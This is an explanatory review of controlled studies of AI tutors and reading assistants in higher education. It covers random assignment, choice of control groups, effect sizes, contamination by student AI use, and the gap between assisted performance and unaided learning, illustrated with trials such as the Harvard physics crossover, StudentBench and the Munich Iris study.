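# Controlled studies of AI tutors and reading assistants in higher education: designs, outcome measures and findings

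## What are AI tutors and reading assistants, and how is a controlled study of them built?

AI tutors and reading assistants are study aids that run on large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A large language model learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a person types. Students quickly began using such software after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. People of college age send nearly half of the messages, and more than a quarter of those messages are about learning. Publishers and library suppliers now offer assistants too. ProQuest (2026), which sells academic databases to libraries, reports that more than 470,000 people have used its assistant on a document.

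Heavy use of an assistant does not show whether students learn more with it than they would have on their own. An assistant can improve a student's essay without teaching the student anything. Researchers therefore have to distinguish assisted performance, which is the quality of a student's work while the assistant is available, from the score on an unaided test, which the student takes without AI or any other help. In a controlled study, researchers compare students who get the assistant with a control group of students who do not. The control group often does independent study, which means working through the same material without AI or a teacher's help.

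### The tools

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach, for instance by giving hints and asking questions instead of handing over answers. The set-up can be as simple as a page of written instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tutor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for an introductory chemistry course at a large American research university. Its instructions tell it to act as a problem-solving coach and not to solve the problem itself. It has to ask one question at a time, keep to three sentences, withhold praise for wrong answers and make its hints more specific after each mistake. The instructions also contain four scripted questions with their correct answers, so the model can check a student's replies against them.

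One problem in the course involves a lump of cobalt containing two kinds of atom, with masses of about 58.93 and 59.93 units. The average mass is 58.99, and the student has to work out how many of the heavier atoms the lump contains. The tutor asked how the two masses relate to the average, and a student wrote "its greater than the both of them?" The tutor replied that the figure is a weighted average, so it must fall between the two masses, and asked how the student could use that to find the proportions.

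Ahtisham and colleagues gave the same mistake to a model told only to respond as a tutor. Its reply marked the step as incorrect and gave the equation and every remaining step. When they added an instruction to guide the student instead of giving the answer, the model produced two further questions and no explanation of the error. Across 150 moments when students were stuck, the model told only to respond as a tutor gave a direct answer in 50.7 percent of its replies, the course's own tutor in 19.3 percent, and the model with the extra instruction in none. Some of the difference may come from the models, since the course tutor's replies came from GPT-4o and the others from the newer GPT 5.6. Even so, tools called "AI tutors" clearly behave quite differently, and a trial report without the instructions doesn't describe a good part of what the students received.

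A general chatbot is an off-the-shelf assistant such as ChatGPT, with no teaching instructions added. A student with an essay due on carbon capture could ask it why the technology costs so much and get a clear explanation, but could also have it write the essay. When Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates access to ChatGPT for an essay assignment, 56 percent asked it to explain concepts and 29 percent asked it to draft text.

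A general chatbot can be made into an AI tutor just by changing its instructions. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a tool for students learning mathematical proof. Its developers first told GPT-4o little more than to keep to mathematics, and it often answered questions outright. They then told it to use Socratic questioning, which leads a student towards the answer through a series of questions. After that, it stopped giving away solutions to homework that students pasted in, although a student who kept typing "Give me the answer" could still get one.

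A reading assistant explains, summarises or answers questions about a text the student is reading. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, describe one example, CourseChat, which they built for a Canadian business school. A student who has just read its explanation of net present value, the value today of money due in the future, can type "Can you show me that with numbers?" The software uses the recent conversation to work out what "that" refers to, searches the assigned module again and returns an explanation with links to the supporting passages. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds passages in the course texts that match the question and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model bases its answer on those passages, but the answer can still be wrong because a model can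 misinterpret a passage it cites.

These categories overlap. CourseChat also sets practice quizzes with hints, and its makers call it a tutor. Students can use ChatGPT as a reading assistant by pasting an article into it. A purpose-built tool adds instructions and access to the student's material. For example, *Iris* (2024) presents a programming tutor of the same name that automatically receives the exercise and the student's code, which a ChatGPT user would have to copy in by hand.

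### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The easiest way to study these tools, comparing the marks of users and non-users at the end of term, can mislead because the two groups may have differed from the start. Consider an invented course of 200 students in which the assistant has no effect on learning. Half the students are keen and average 80 on the final test, and the other half average 60. If 80 of the keen students and 20 of the others use the assistant, users average 76 and non-users 64, a 12-point gap that the assistant did not cause. If struggling students were instead the ones who sought help, a useful assistant could look harmful.

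The publisher McGraw Hill faced this problem when it analysed the use of its AI Reader in the records of more than 2,000 students. Most never used the tool, some tried it a few times, and a group of "power users" used it at least ten times. The company acknowledges that these groups also made different choices about how to study, so its analysts compared the same students before and after the tool's introduction and adjusted statistically for their characteristics. This is much better than a raw comparison, but the adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and databases don't record how much a student wants to pass.

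Self-selection becomes a bigger problem as a course goes on. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, which looks at students who read and critique research papers, many decided whether and how to use a language model after seeing how it affected their exam performance. By the end of such a course, the remaining users may be mostly those it helped.

In random assignment, researchers use a computer's random numbers to decide who gets the assistant, so students don't choose for themselves. In the invented course, each group would have about 50 keen students and 50 others, both groups would average about 70, and the useless assistant would show an effect close to zero. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody has measured or thought of, which is its great advantage over statistical adjustment. The balance is only approximate, because chance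 can put more of the keen students in one group, especially when the groups are small.

### Ways of drawing the lots

In a between-subjects design, each student experiences one condition. Contractor and Reyes ran a study of this kind with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o already open in the browser. The other group could use only traditional sources. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a retention test, which is a test given days or weeks after studying, and wrote a second essay, both without AI.

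The study had eight time slots, each with two computer labs running side by side. Within each slot, the researchers randomly assigned every student to a seat in one of the two labs, then randomly chose which lab would allow AI. Everyone in a room therefore worked under the same rules, so the proctors could spot a breach. The drawback is that anything else that happened in a room, such as a confusing announcement, affected only one condition. Over sixteen lab sessions, such accidents should mostly cancel out.

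Random assignment determines who is offered the assistant, but students still decide whether to use it. Only about 70 percent of the Middlebury students who were free to use AI did so, a share researchers call the take-up. Contractor and Reyes compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, which gives an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the assistant. If they had dropped the roughly 30 percent who abstained, they would again have been comparing students who chose to use AI with students who had no choice. The same problem arises in comparisons between types of user within the assisted group, such as students who asked ChatGPT for explanations and students who had it write the essay.

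In a crossover design, every student experiences both conditions, half of them in one order and half in the other. The best-known example is Kestin and colleagues' trial in Harvard's introductory physics course. According to *LLM education*, a set of notes on the research, its two conditions were an active-learning session in class and a lesson at home with an AI tutor that used GPT-4. Because each student serves as his or her own comparison, differences in ability between students largely cancel out, and the study needs fewer students. Students can't unlearn the first lesson before starting the second, so each period needs its own topic. The design also can't show how the conditions differ in their effect on an outcome such as the final exam, because both will have contributed to it.

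Cluster randomisation means randomly assigning whole classes or instructors, rather than individual students, to a condition. It suits courses in which classmates talk to each other. If half a seminar has the assistant, the other half will hear about it and may well try it. This use of AI by students in the control group, known as contamination, shrinks the difference that researchers are trying to measure. Randomising whole sections keeps the groups further apart. However, students in one section share a teacher, a timetable and a mood, so 200 students in ten sections provide less information than 200 students assigned individually. With only two sections, researchers cannot separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of having a better teacher.

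### Putting the result on a common scale

Trials score their tests on different scales, such as marks out of 20 or percentages, so researchers convert the results to effect sizes to compare them. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose five students in a control group score 50, 50, 60, 70 and 70, an average of 60. Their distances from the average are 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10 points, and the squares of these add up to 400. Dividing by four, one less than the number of students, gives 100, and the square root of 100 is a standard deviation of 10. Five students with an assistant score 52, 57, 63, 70 and 78, an average of 64. The effect size is (64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted student scored higher than about 66 percent of the control group,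 compared with 50 percent if the groups' averages had been equal.

The groups are so small that the figure means almost nothing. If the top student in the assisted group had scored 58 instead of 78, both groups would have averaged 60.

It's worth looking at both percentage points and standard deviations when a study gives them, because the conversion can hide information, as the Middlebury results show. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the control group, whose average was 56.3 percent. Contractor and Reyes report this as 0.28 SD, which implies a wide spread of scores, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The test had only five questions, each worth 20 points, so the gain was roughly a third of a question per student. On the test a week later, the difference was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The gain had fallen by almost half in points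 but only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

### A worked case: Claude as a reading companion

In *LLMs as Academic Reading Companions*, published in March 2024, Chen and Leitch (2024) of the University of Maryland proposed to test whether Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, helps students with difficult academic texts. They chose it for its ability to summarise long documents, its conversational manner and Anthropic's stated commitment to safety. They mention no added teaching instructions, so in the terms above it is a general chatbot used as a reading assistant.

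In the planned between-subjects study, 60 adult volunteers from two graduate courses in interaction design would be randomly assigned to two groups of 30, one with Claude and one without, for a semester. Both groups would fill in surveys before, during and after the study about their comprehension and their engagement in the work. The students with Claude would also share their conversations with it, and five of them would be interviewed at the end.

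In their abstract, Chen and Leitch present the study as completed, writing that "initial findings demonstrate tangible improvements in reading comprehension and engagement" compared with unsupported independent study. Their conclusion also refers to initial empirical evidence. But the section in between is headed "Proposed study methodology" and states that recruitment "will occur" through an announcement in class. There they write, "We predict initial findings will demonstrate tangible improvements in reading comprehension and interest". The paper contains no participant count, survey averages, test scores, or quotations from dialogues or interviews. Perhaps Chen and Leitch wrote the abstract for the study they expected to have finished. The paper describes a planned study, and the gain in comprehension it reports is a prediction.

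No results from the trial seem to have been published. Chen's *Curriculum Vitae* (July 2025) lists the 2024 paper as a conference workshop contribution, but neither the CV nor the publication list on Chen's website has an entry for the trial's results.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a chapter of Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Stethoscopes to #SelfCare* (2025), which reports on 14 master's students at Maryland during the spring and fall semesters of 2024. The data came from three surveys over the semester, an hour-long interview with each student, and records of conversations with language models, which ten students supplied. Leitch, who also taught the students, conducted the interviews, which probably made it harder for them to be frank about letting a chatbot do the reading. The study had no control group, and Chen reports no result on comprehension, focusing instead on how students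 decide when to trust a machine's output. Chen never describes the study as the trial from the 2024 paper, so the link is a guess based on the timing and methods.

*Evaluating Machine Expertise* (Chen and Leitch, 2025), a short workshop paper on the same 14 students, cites the pair's earlier paper for the idea of a machine that can talk back, not for any finding. One student told Chen and Leitch that code from Claude could be checked by running it, but that Claude couldn't be trusted with "more hardcore academic texts". This is one person's opinion, but it concerns the task on which the trial was to test Claude.

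Although the trial was never run, its plan is a useful example because it leaves open most of the decisions that a good study of this kind requires. In the abstract, the control group studies without support, but the plan does not forbid these students from using AI or include a way to check whether they did. Only the students with Claude would submit dialogues. By 2024 any student could open ChatGPT in another tab, and these 60 students would have been in the same two classrooms. If the control students had also used chatbots, the trial could have found no difference even if Claude helped.

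The outcome measures are weaker than the word "comprehension" in the abstract suggests, because students would have rated their own understanding and the plan includes no unaided test. By contrast, the Middlebury experiment measured what students knew after they no longer had the chatbot.

The study's most attractive feature is its length. A 35-minute lab session can't show how reading habits change over a semester, and there is reason to think they do. One of Chen's participants began the term using a language model to understand the readings. By the middle of the term, short of time, the same student was pasting in whole assignment prompts to get answers to submit. Fu and Hiniker (2025), in *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI*, collected 124 sessions in which undergraduates used AI tools on their assigned readings, and found that the students read more passively as the weeks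 went on. A mid-semester survey might detect such a change, and the dialogues would show it better. But the software can also change during a long study. Chen and Leitch don't name a version of Claude, and Anthropic released a new generation, Claude 3, in the same month as their proposal.

A controlled study also needs enough students to detect an effect. Chen and Leitch calculated that 52 students would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect if there was one. They had 60 volunteers, so eight could drop out over the semester without taking the study below that number. Chen's later study recruited from two courses in the same department across two semesters and had 14 students.

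## What should students with an assistant be compared with?

Chen and Leitch did not specify what their control group would do, yet an effect size depends on the control group as much as on the assistant. The same assistant might beat a textbook, do about as well as a web search and fall short of a good human tutor. Weidlich and colleagues have criticised published studies of ChatGPT for using control groups that make the results hard to interpret.

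| What the control group does | Question the trial can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the same text or material alone | Does adding an assistant to the material help? | Students in real courses seldom have so little help |
| Searches the web | Does an assistant teach more than the help students could already find? | Search engines now show AI-written answers too |
| Takes the course as usual | Does adding an assistant to this course raise results? | Students can get AI elsewhere, and extra study time may explain a gain |
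| Attends a taught class | Does a lesson with an assistant teach as much as a lesson with a teacher? | Place, pace, company and teacher all change at once |
| Works with a human tutor | Is the assistant as good as a person teaching one to one? | Tutors are expensive, so the result may rest on a few of them |
| Does something unrelated | Is time with the assistant better than no study? | Any other hour of study might have worked as well |
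| Uses the same assistant differently | Which way of using it teaches more? | Neither way may be better than having no assistant |

### The material alone, or a web search

Fischer and colleagues gave their control group only a textbook. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial at Wuhan University in which 187 dental students spent a week learning operative skills from videos, some of them with ChatGPT-3.5 as well. If the others used only the videos, any difference between the groups comes from adding the chatbot.

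However, students who get stuck usually look things up, so a web search is often the more realistic comparison. At Jinan University in China, 125 third-year medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT-4 or ordinary internet resources. Fifteen withdrew, and among the rest, the ChatGPT group scored 0.40 SD higher on an unaided test. At European University Cyprus, second-year dental students either used ChatGPT or searched the literature for an assignment on radiation biology. The ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher on a surprise unaided test.

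A larger and more tightly supervised trial found no such effect. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. Some could use ChatGPT freely, some had ChatGPT with brief advice on learning from it, and the control group could only browse the web. On the unaided test, the free users scored 0.04 SD above the control group and the advised users 0.12 SD below it, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trials differ too much in subject matter and length of study to attribute their different results to any one cause. Students probably have more to ask about during a week of orthopaedics revision than after a first lesson in Esperanto.

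### The course as usual

A university considering an assistant mostly wants to know what it would add to courses that already have lectures, problem sets and office hours. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, made this comparison with 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their instructors either immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD. This gain is on top of normal teaching, but the comparison can't show whether the same effort spent on extra practice sheets, for example, would have raised scores as much.

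Affonso Peyre (2025) registered a smaller trial, *AI Tutor and Student Outcomes*, in four introductory microeconomics courses at Arizona State University for autumn 2025. The plan was for 250 students to get AI tutors for five topics, including demand, supply and elasticity, and for another 250 to get only the standard course materials. A computer would randomly split students with similar high-school grades between the two groups, so that neither group started with stronger students.

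The plan matches the two groups unusually closely on everything except the bot. Students in the first group receive an email introducing each bot, and the control group receives an email on the same schedule telling them to review the course material. The reminders before major exams match in structure and tone. The control group's emails matter because a weekly message about demand curves may by itself prompt a student to open the textbook. Both groups also complete the same first assignment, which instructors mark for completion, but only the first group does it with a bot.

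Since the bots cover only certain topics, the exams could provide an extra check. If the bots work, their users should score higher on questions about elasticity but no higher on topics that had no bot. Higher scores on both would point to another cause, such as greater effort. Lower scores on the topics without a bot would suggest that students had taken time away from them. The registration doesn't specify the language model or the exam rules, and the registry lists no results.

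### A taught class: the Harvard physics trial

Kestin and colleagues compared their AI tutor with in-class active learning, a form of teaching with a strong record (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). They ran a crossover trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students in Harvard's introductory physics course for the life sciences. The topic was surface tension in the first week and fluid flow in the second. Each week, half the students went to class while the other half did the lesson at home with PS2 Pal, the GPT-4 tutor. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

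The class used active learning, in which students work on problems together with feedback from the instructor and get explanations after they have struggled a little. The home lesson had the same activities. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, Kestin gave the tutor worked solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for class. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reproduces the tutor's instructions, which are to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem first, though it may give the answer to a student who demands it.

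The detailed figures come from reports on an early version of the paper. Liang gives a median of 2.75 out of 6 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the home lesson with the tutor. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports mean scores of 3.6 after the class and 4.4 after the home lesson. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a commentary on an economics blog, gives a difference of 0.63 SD after adjusting for the first test, the midterm exam and earlier proficiency in physics. This is a large effect for a single lesson, but the students took the test straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

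Liang, whose company makes AI tutors, points out that the students at home might have had PS2 Pal or another chatbot open during that test. According to The Hechinger Report, proctors supervised the home sessions over Zoom, which would have made cheating harder but not impossible.

The students at home also seem to have finished sooner, with a median of 49 minutes against the 60 that Kestin and colleagues assumed for the class. But students in a class spend some of that time waiting for other people. The times at home ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes, so a few students can hardly have done the lesson and others spent more than three times as long as the class.

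Students rated four survey statements from 1 to 5, covering engagement, motivation, enjoyment and confidence that they could learn difficult physics with effort. Kestin and colleagues report that students felt more engaged and more motivated with the tutor. The engagement question asked some students about "interacting with the AI" and others about the lecture, and feeling engaged by a chatbot can be quite different from feeling engaged by a room full of people.

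These results don't compare the AI tutor with independent study. The two lessons differed in location, pace and whether students worked with others, as well as in who gave the feedback. Kestin and his co-author Kelly Miller think that personal feedback and working at their own pace both helped students. Students at home with the same problems and worked solutions could also have set their own pace. If they had averaged 4.4, the language model would have added nothing, whereas an average of 3.0 would mean it added more than the comparison with the class suggests. Distinguishing between these possibilities would have required a third group working at home without the tutor.

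Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning in university science courses, but that average comes from comparisons with traditional teaching, not with working through good problems at home. It therefore doesn't show that a tutor that beats active learning would beat studying alone by even more. Kestin doesn't treat the result as a case for replacing classes. He told The Hechinger Report that he wants to use the tutor to introduce topics before class, so that class time can go to harder problems.

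### A human tutor or an unrelated video: StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in summer 2026 with two control groups. The researchers recruited students through the platform Handshake, whose AI arm funded the work, and paid them $50 a session. The analysis covers 2,383 adults with a median age of 21, of whom 86 took part twice. Participants prepared for the quantitative or verbal part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study.

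In each session, a student took a 27-question test, spent about five minutes reviewing the mistakes, had an hour of tutoring or videos, and then took a second, unaided test with new questions. A computer assigned the tutoring or videos at random. In 2,139 sessions, the student spent the hour typing to one of 13 AI tutors, which ran on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The AI tutors were instructed to teach methods and not hand over answers. In 140 sessions, an experienced GRE tutor taught the student by video call. In the other 190, the student watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.

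After adjustment for starting scores, the video group improved by 7.8 percentage points, the students with human tutors by 14.9 and those with AI tutors by about 14. More than half of the AI group's improvement was therefore not due to tutoring, and presumably came from having just taken a similar test and gone over their mistakes. Without the video group for comparison, all of the improvement would have looked like an effect of the AI tutor. The improvement attributable to the tutoring is 6.15 points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27.

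Northcutt and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare the AI tutors with the human ones. A small trial can easily miss a large difference between two treatments, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and check whether the plausible range for the true difference stays within that limit in either direction. The limit here was 0.25 SD, or 4.09 percentage points. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the 90 percent confidence interval, from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, was within the limit for equivalence.

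That limit is generous. Human tutoring beat the videos by 7.04 points, and an AI tutor that provided only about 40 percent of that benefit would have counted as equivalent. Even at the lower end of the measured interval, the AI tutors provided about two-thirds of the benefit, more than the limit required. On the verbal part alone, though, they were 2.19 points behind the human tutors and failed the equivalence test.

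The comparison also relied on few human tutors, with only nine for each part. Many sessions shared a tutor or a student, which linked 102 of the 140 into one cluster. The test had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, about as much independent information as two or three unconnected tutors would provide. Equivalence held when Northcutt and colleagues left out the students who took part twice, but it did not hold for either part in a simpler analysis that grouped sessions by tutor and did not adjust for starting scores. I read the result as good evidence that AI tutors came close to these human tutors in mathematics, and as weaker evidence about verbal reasoning or human tutors in general.

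The videos are a good control for the effect of taking a test twice and for tiredness after an hour at a screen, but not for practice. The students with AI tutors spent their hour on GRE problems, while the video group did none. The 6.15 points therefore combine any effect of the tutor's explanations with any effect of an hour's practice. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working through practice problems without a tutor.

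A trial can compare students who use an AI tutor both with students who have a human tutor and with students who learn alone. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a review, describes a trial by Sun and colleagues in which 41 medical students learned with an AI tutor, 41 with a human tutor and 42 by themselves. With all three groups, researchers can separate the effect of having a tutor from the effect of practice, and can tell whether it matters that the tutor is human.

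### Study time and novelty

Everyone in StudentBench had one hour, while the Harvard students at home could take as long as they liked. When students choose how long to study, an assistant can raise scores just by getting them to study longer. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) reports that exercises with AI tutors lengthened study by an average of 5.5 minutes in an elective class and 10.3 minutes in a compulsory one. Scores on the next four-point quiz rose by 0.16 points in the elective class and 0.05 points in the compulsory one. The class with more extra time gained less, so time alone doesn't explain the difference in gains. Still, the elective class might have gained just as much from a different exercise that added 5.5 minutes.

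Giving both groups equal time rules out differences in study time as an explanation for the results, but it hides any time the assistant saves. If an assistant can teach in 40 minutes what otherwise takes an hour, a fixed one-hour session leaves the student with 20 spare minutes. An assistant can also take time away from more useful work. In the Nottingham trial, students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions in the same period than students without it. Both designs are defensible, but trials that let students choose how long to study should report the minutes spent alongside the scores.

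Novelty is harder to deal with. Students may concentrate because a tool is new and lose interest by the fourth week, and a trial with one AI lesson per student can't distinguish this from a lasting benefit. The Hechinger Report raises this question about PS2 Pal, since the home sessions were scheduled and supervised, and even motivated Harvard students might not open the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin's next step was to test it for a whole semester. Teachers may also put more effort into a course the first time they try something new. Li and colleagues observed few classes in a second or third term with AI, so the gain they found may partly reflect extra attention in the first year.

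### Fairness to the control group

Students may reasonably object to going without an assistant that could raise their marks, and universities sometimes forbid withholding one. In a crossover study, every student has the assistant for part of the study. Li and colleagues instead gave it to the control classes a term later.

*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had already had a turn with an AI tool with students still waiting for theirs. In autumn 2025, 759 MBA students at an American business school were given a voice-based AI discussion partner for two of ten case discussions, assigned at random. After both turns, students made about 31 percent more voluntary contributions in each later class. The study measured speaking in class and had no unaided test of learning. Its design couldn't have shown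 the tool's effect on a final exam, because by the end of term every student had had access to it for two classes.

A fourth solution is to let all students use the assistant but encourage only some, chosen at random, to do so. This denies no one access, but the two groups may end up using the assistant almost equally.

### When the control group uses AI too

Contamination used to mean that a few students in the control group had gained access to the assistant, but AI use among control students is now normal. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95 percent of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates polled in December 2025 used AI in some way, up from 66 percent in the 2024 survey. For assessed work, 61 percent had used it to explain concepts, 49 percent to summarise an article and 36 percent to search the internet. A company that sells digital study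 tools sponsored the survey, but most students would still be using AI even if the figures were considerably exaggerated. A control group told simply to study as usual will therefore include many students who ask a chatbot for explanations.

Supervision in a lab prevents most hidden AI use in the control group. Online, researchers can at least try to measure it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment on work tasks rather than students' learning, recorded when people left the task's web page. In the control group, 31 percent did, but this is weak evidence of AI use because 19 percent of the people with an assistant also left. The researchers therefore also looked at what people wrote. They found direct signs of AI use for 6 percent of the control group and sudden jumps in the length of the text for another 7 percent. After allowing for this hidden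 use, they estimated that AI use differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups.

A short calculation shows how much such use matters. Suppose that both groups would average *b* if nobody had an assistant, and that using one raises a student's score by *e*. If a share *p* of the students who are offered an assistant use it, their group averages *b* + *e* × *p*. If a share *q* of the control group use one as well, that group averages *b* + *e* × *q*. Subtracting the second average from the first removes *b* and leaves

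observed effect = *e* × (*p* − *q*).

If the true effect of using an assistant is 0.30 SD, and 70 percent of the offered group and 40 percent of the control group use one, the trial will show an average difference of 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.09 SD. This is less than a third of the true effect. Of the missing 0.21 SD, 0.09 is lost because some students ignored the offer, and 0.12 because some control students used an assistant anyway (contamination).

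Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested an assistant in an econometrics course at a Chilean university in the second half of 2025. He had built it on ChatGPT using material from ten earlier semesters. The university's rules didn't let him withhold it, so before the midterm he emailed a random third of the students to encourage them to use it. Among the 303 students in the analysis, 51 percent of the control group used the assistant anyway, and the emails raised use by only 11 percentage points. Midterm scores rose by 0.05 SD, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

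Rearranging the formula to divide 0.053 by 0.112 gives an effect of use of about 0.47 SD. The division increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly −1.6 to 2.5 SD, which includes both large harm and large benefit. Gallegos concludes that encouraging adoption was not enough to produce measurable gains. That is a fair conclusion about the emails, but the trial provides almost no evidence about how the assistant affected the students who used it.

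The formula also assumes that the offer affects results only by getting students to use the assistant. If an email about the assistant reminds a student to start revising, the student may improve without opening the assistant, and the calculation will count the improvement as an effect of the assistant. The matching emails in the Arizona trial guard against this. Where the effect of use varies between students, the calculation gives the average effect for those who used the assistant because of the offer, provided that the offer discouraged nobody from using it. The average excludes students who would have used the assistant without the offer and those who would not have used it even with the offer.

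Studies that estimate the effect of using an assistant also need to define "use." In the MBA trial, between 92 and 99 percent of the students assigned to a session had at least one conversation with the AI, but only 38 to 67 percent had one that lasted at least ten minutes. Classmates without access that day had no conversations with it. Counting only the longer conversations as use could therefore double the estimated effect or more, but this would be valid only if the shorter ones had no effect.

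The two groups may also be using different AI tools. In Gallegos's course, 95 percent of the control group for the final exam said they used some AI tool to study, so any comparison there was largely between a course-specific assistant and ChatGPT or its rivals. For that exam, he instead tested the effect of advice on using the assistant as a tutor. Everyone kept access to the assistant, and about half the students, again chosen at random, received the advice. They scored 0.22 SD higher than the others.

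## How do studies measure comprehension and learning?

A trial can also produce very different results for the same students depending on what the researchers measure. They can mark the work students produce while using the assistant, test the students without it on the same day or weeks later, set them a new kind of problem, or use their course grades.

### The Munich programming trial

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Bassner et al., 2026) reports a trial at the Technical University of Munich that measured assisted performance and learning separately. The researchers randomly assigned 452 students in an introductory programming course to three groups for a 90-minute Java exercise. The task was to add up numbers with a program that splits the work among threads, parts of the program that run at the same time. One group could use Iris,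 the university's programming tutor, and another could use ChatGPT without restrictions. The control group had only traditional web resources.

*An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes four levels of help that Iris gives. It can draw attention to a line of code, ask a guiding question, comment on the general approach or show an example of a similar pattern. It also checks each reply for a leaked solution before the student sees it. Neither account gives the trial's language models or data collection dates. The version described in *Iris* ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the team may have changed the model before the trial.

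Most of the figures below come from *Study Results*, the Iris project's own results page. Contractor and Reyes calculated the gains on the unaided test, which students took under supervision.

| | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 88 | 91 | 96 |
| Average score on the exercise | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Gain on the unaided test, relative to the control group | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD | – |
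| Frustration (average rating) | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation (average rating) | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

On the exercise, students with ChatGPT scored more than twice as high as the control group, a difference of 1.10 SD, and students with Iris scored 0.76 SD above the control group. On the unaided test, all three groups knew more than before the exercise, but the AI groups gained no more than the control group. A separate test of code comprehension found no significant difference either.

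With about 90 students per group, the margin of error for the effect on learning is roughly 0.3 SD in either direction, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. But it rules out a gain in knowledge anywhere near as large as the gain in marks.

The analysis leaves out 177 of the 452 students, or 39 percent. The project's page attributes this to "quality filters" but doesn't list them. If the three groups started out equal in size, each lost between about 55 and 63 students, so no group lost far more than the others. But the kinds of students removed could still have differed between groups. For example, a filter for low effort might have removed discouraged students from the control group, while in the ChatGPT group it might have removed students who pasted in an answer and left. The remaining groups would then differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

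Both tools lowered frustration during the exercise by more than 0.8 SD. Iris also raised intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, by 0.55 SD over the control group, which is decent evidence that it motivates students. ChatGPT's increase of 0.32 SD was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The team concludes that only Iris improves motivation, but the evidence that it does so better than ChatGPT is weak, because the difference between the two tools wasn't significant either (p = 0.234).

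Students rated ChatGPT as easier to use and more helpful with the exercise, which Bassner and colleagues call a "comfort trap". On the unaided test, the ChatGPT group learned about as much as the other two groups, which doesn't support the university summary's claim that the feeling of smooth progress hides "less learning". But the ratings followed the exercise marks rather than the test scores, which is a good reason to be wary of using satisfaction to measure learning.

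Students' ratings of their own knowledge can also be misleading. In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points but left self-rated knowledge essentially unchanged. Self-ratings, which Chen and Leitch planned to rely on, would not have shown that gain.

Assisted performance is still worth measuring, because a student who will always have an assistant at work may mainly need to know whether they can produce a working program with its help. As a measure of learning, though, assisted scores count the assistant's abilities as the student's own.

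### Recall, inference and application

An unaided test removes the assistant's contribution, but it can test quite different things depending on its questions. Consider an invented passage:

"Until the bridge opened in 1932, farmers in the valley sent their goods to the city by ferry, a journey of two days. The bridge cut it to three hours. Within five years, most of the farmers had given up making cheese and were selling milk."

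Three questions on it could be:

- Recall: How long did the ferry journey take? (Two days.)
- Inference: Why did the farmers switch from cheese to milk? (Milk would have spoiled on the ferry but reached the city fresh by road.)
- Application: A new railway cuts the journey from a fishing port to the capital from three days to five hours. What would you expect to happen to the port's trade in salted fish? (It would shrink, because fresh fish could now reach the capital.)

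A student can answer the recall question by remembering two words. A student who still has the passage doesn't need to remember anything, so the question measures how quickly they can find a line. The inference question requires the student to know that milk spoils, which the passage doesn't say. The application question requires the student to recognise the same cause in a different trade.

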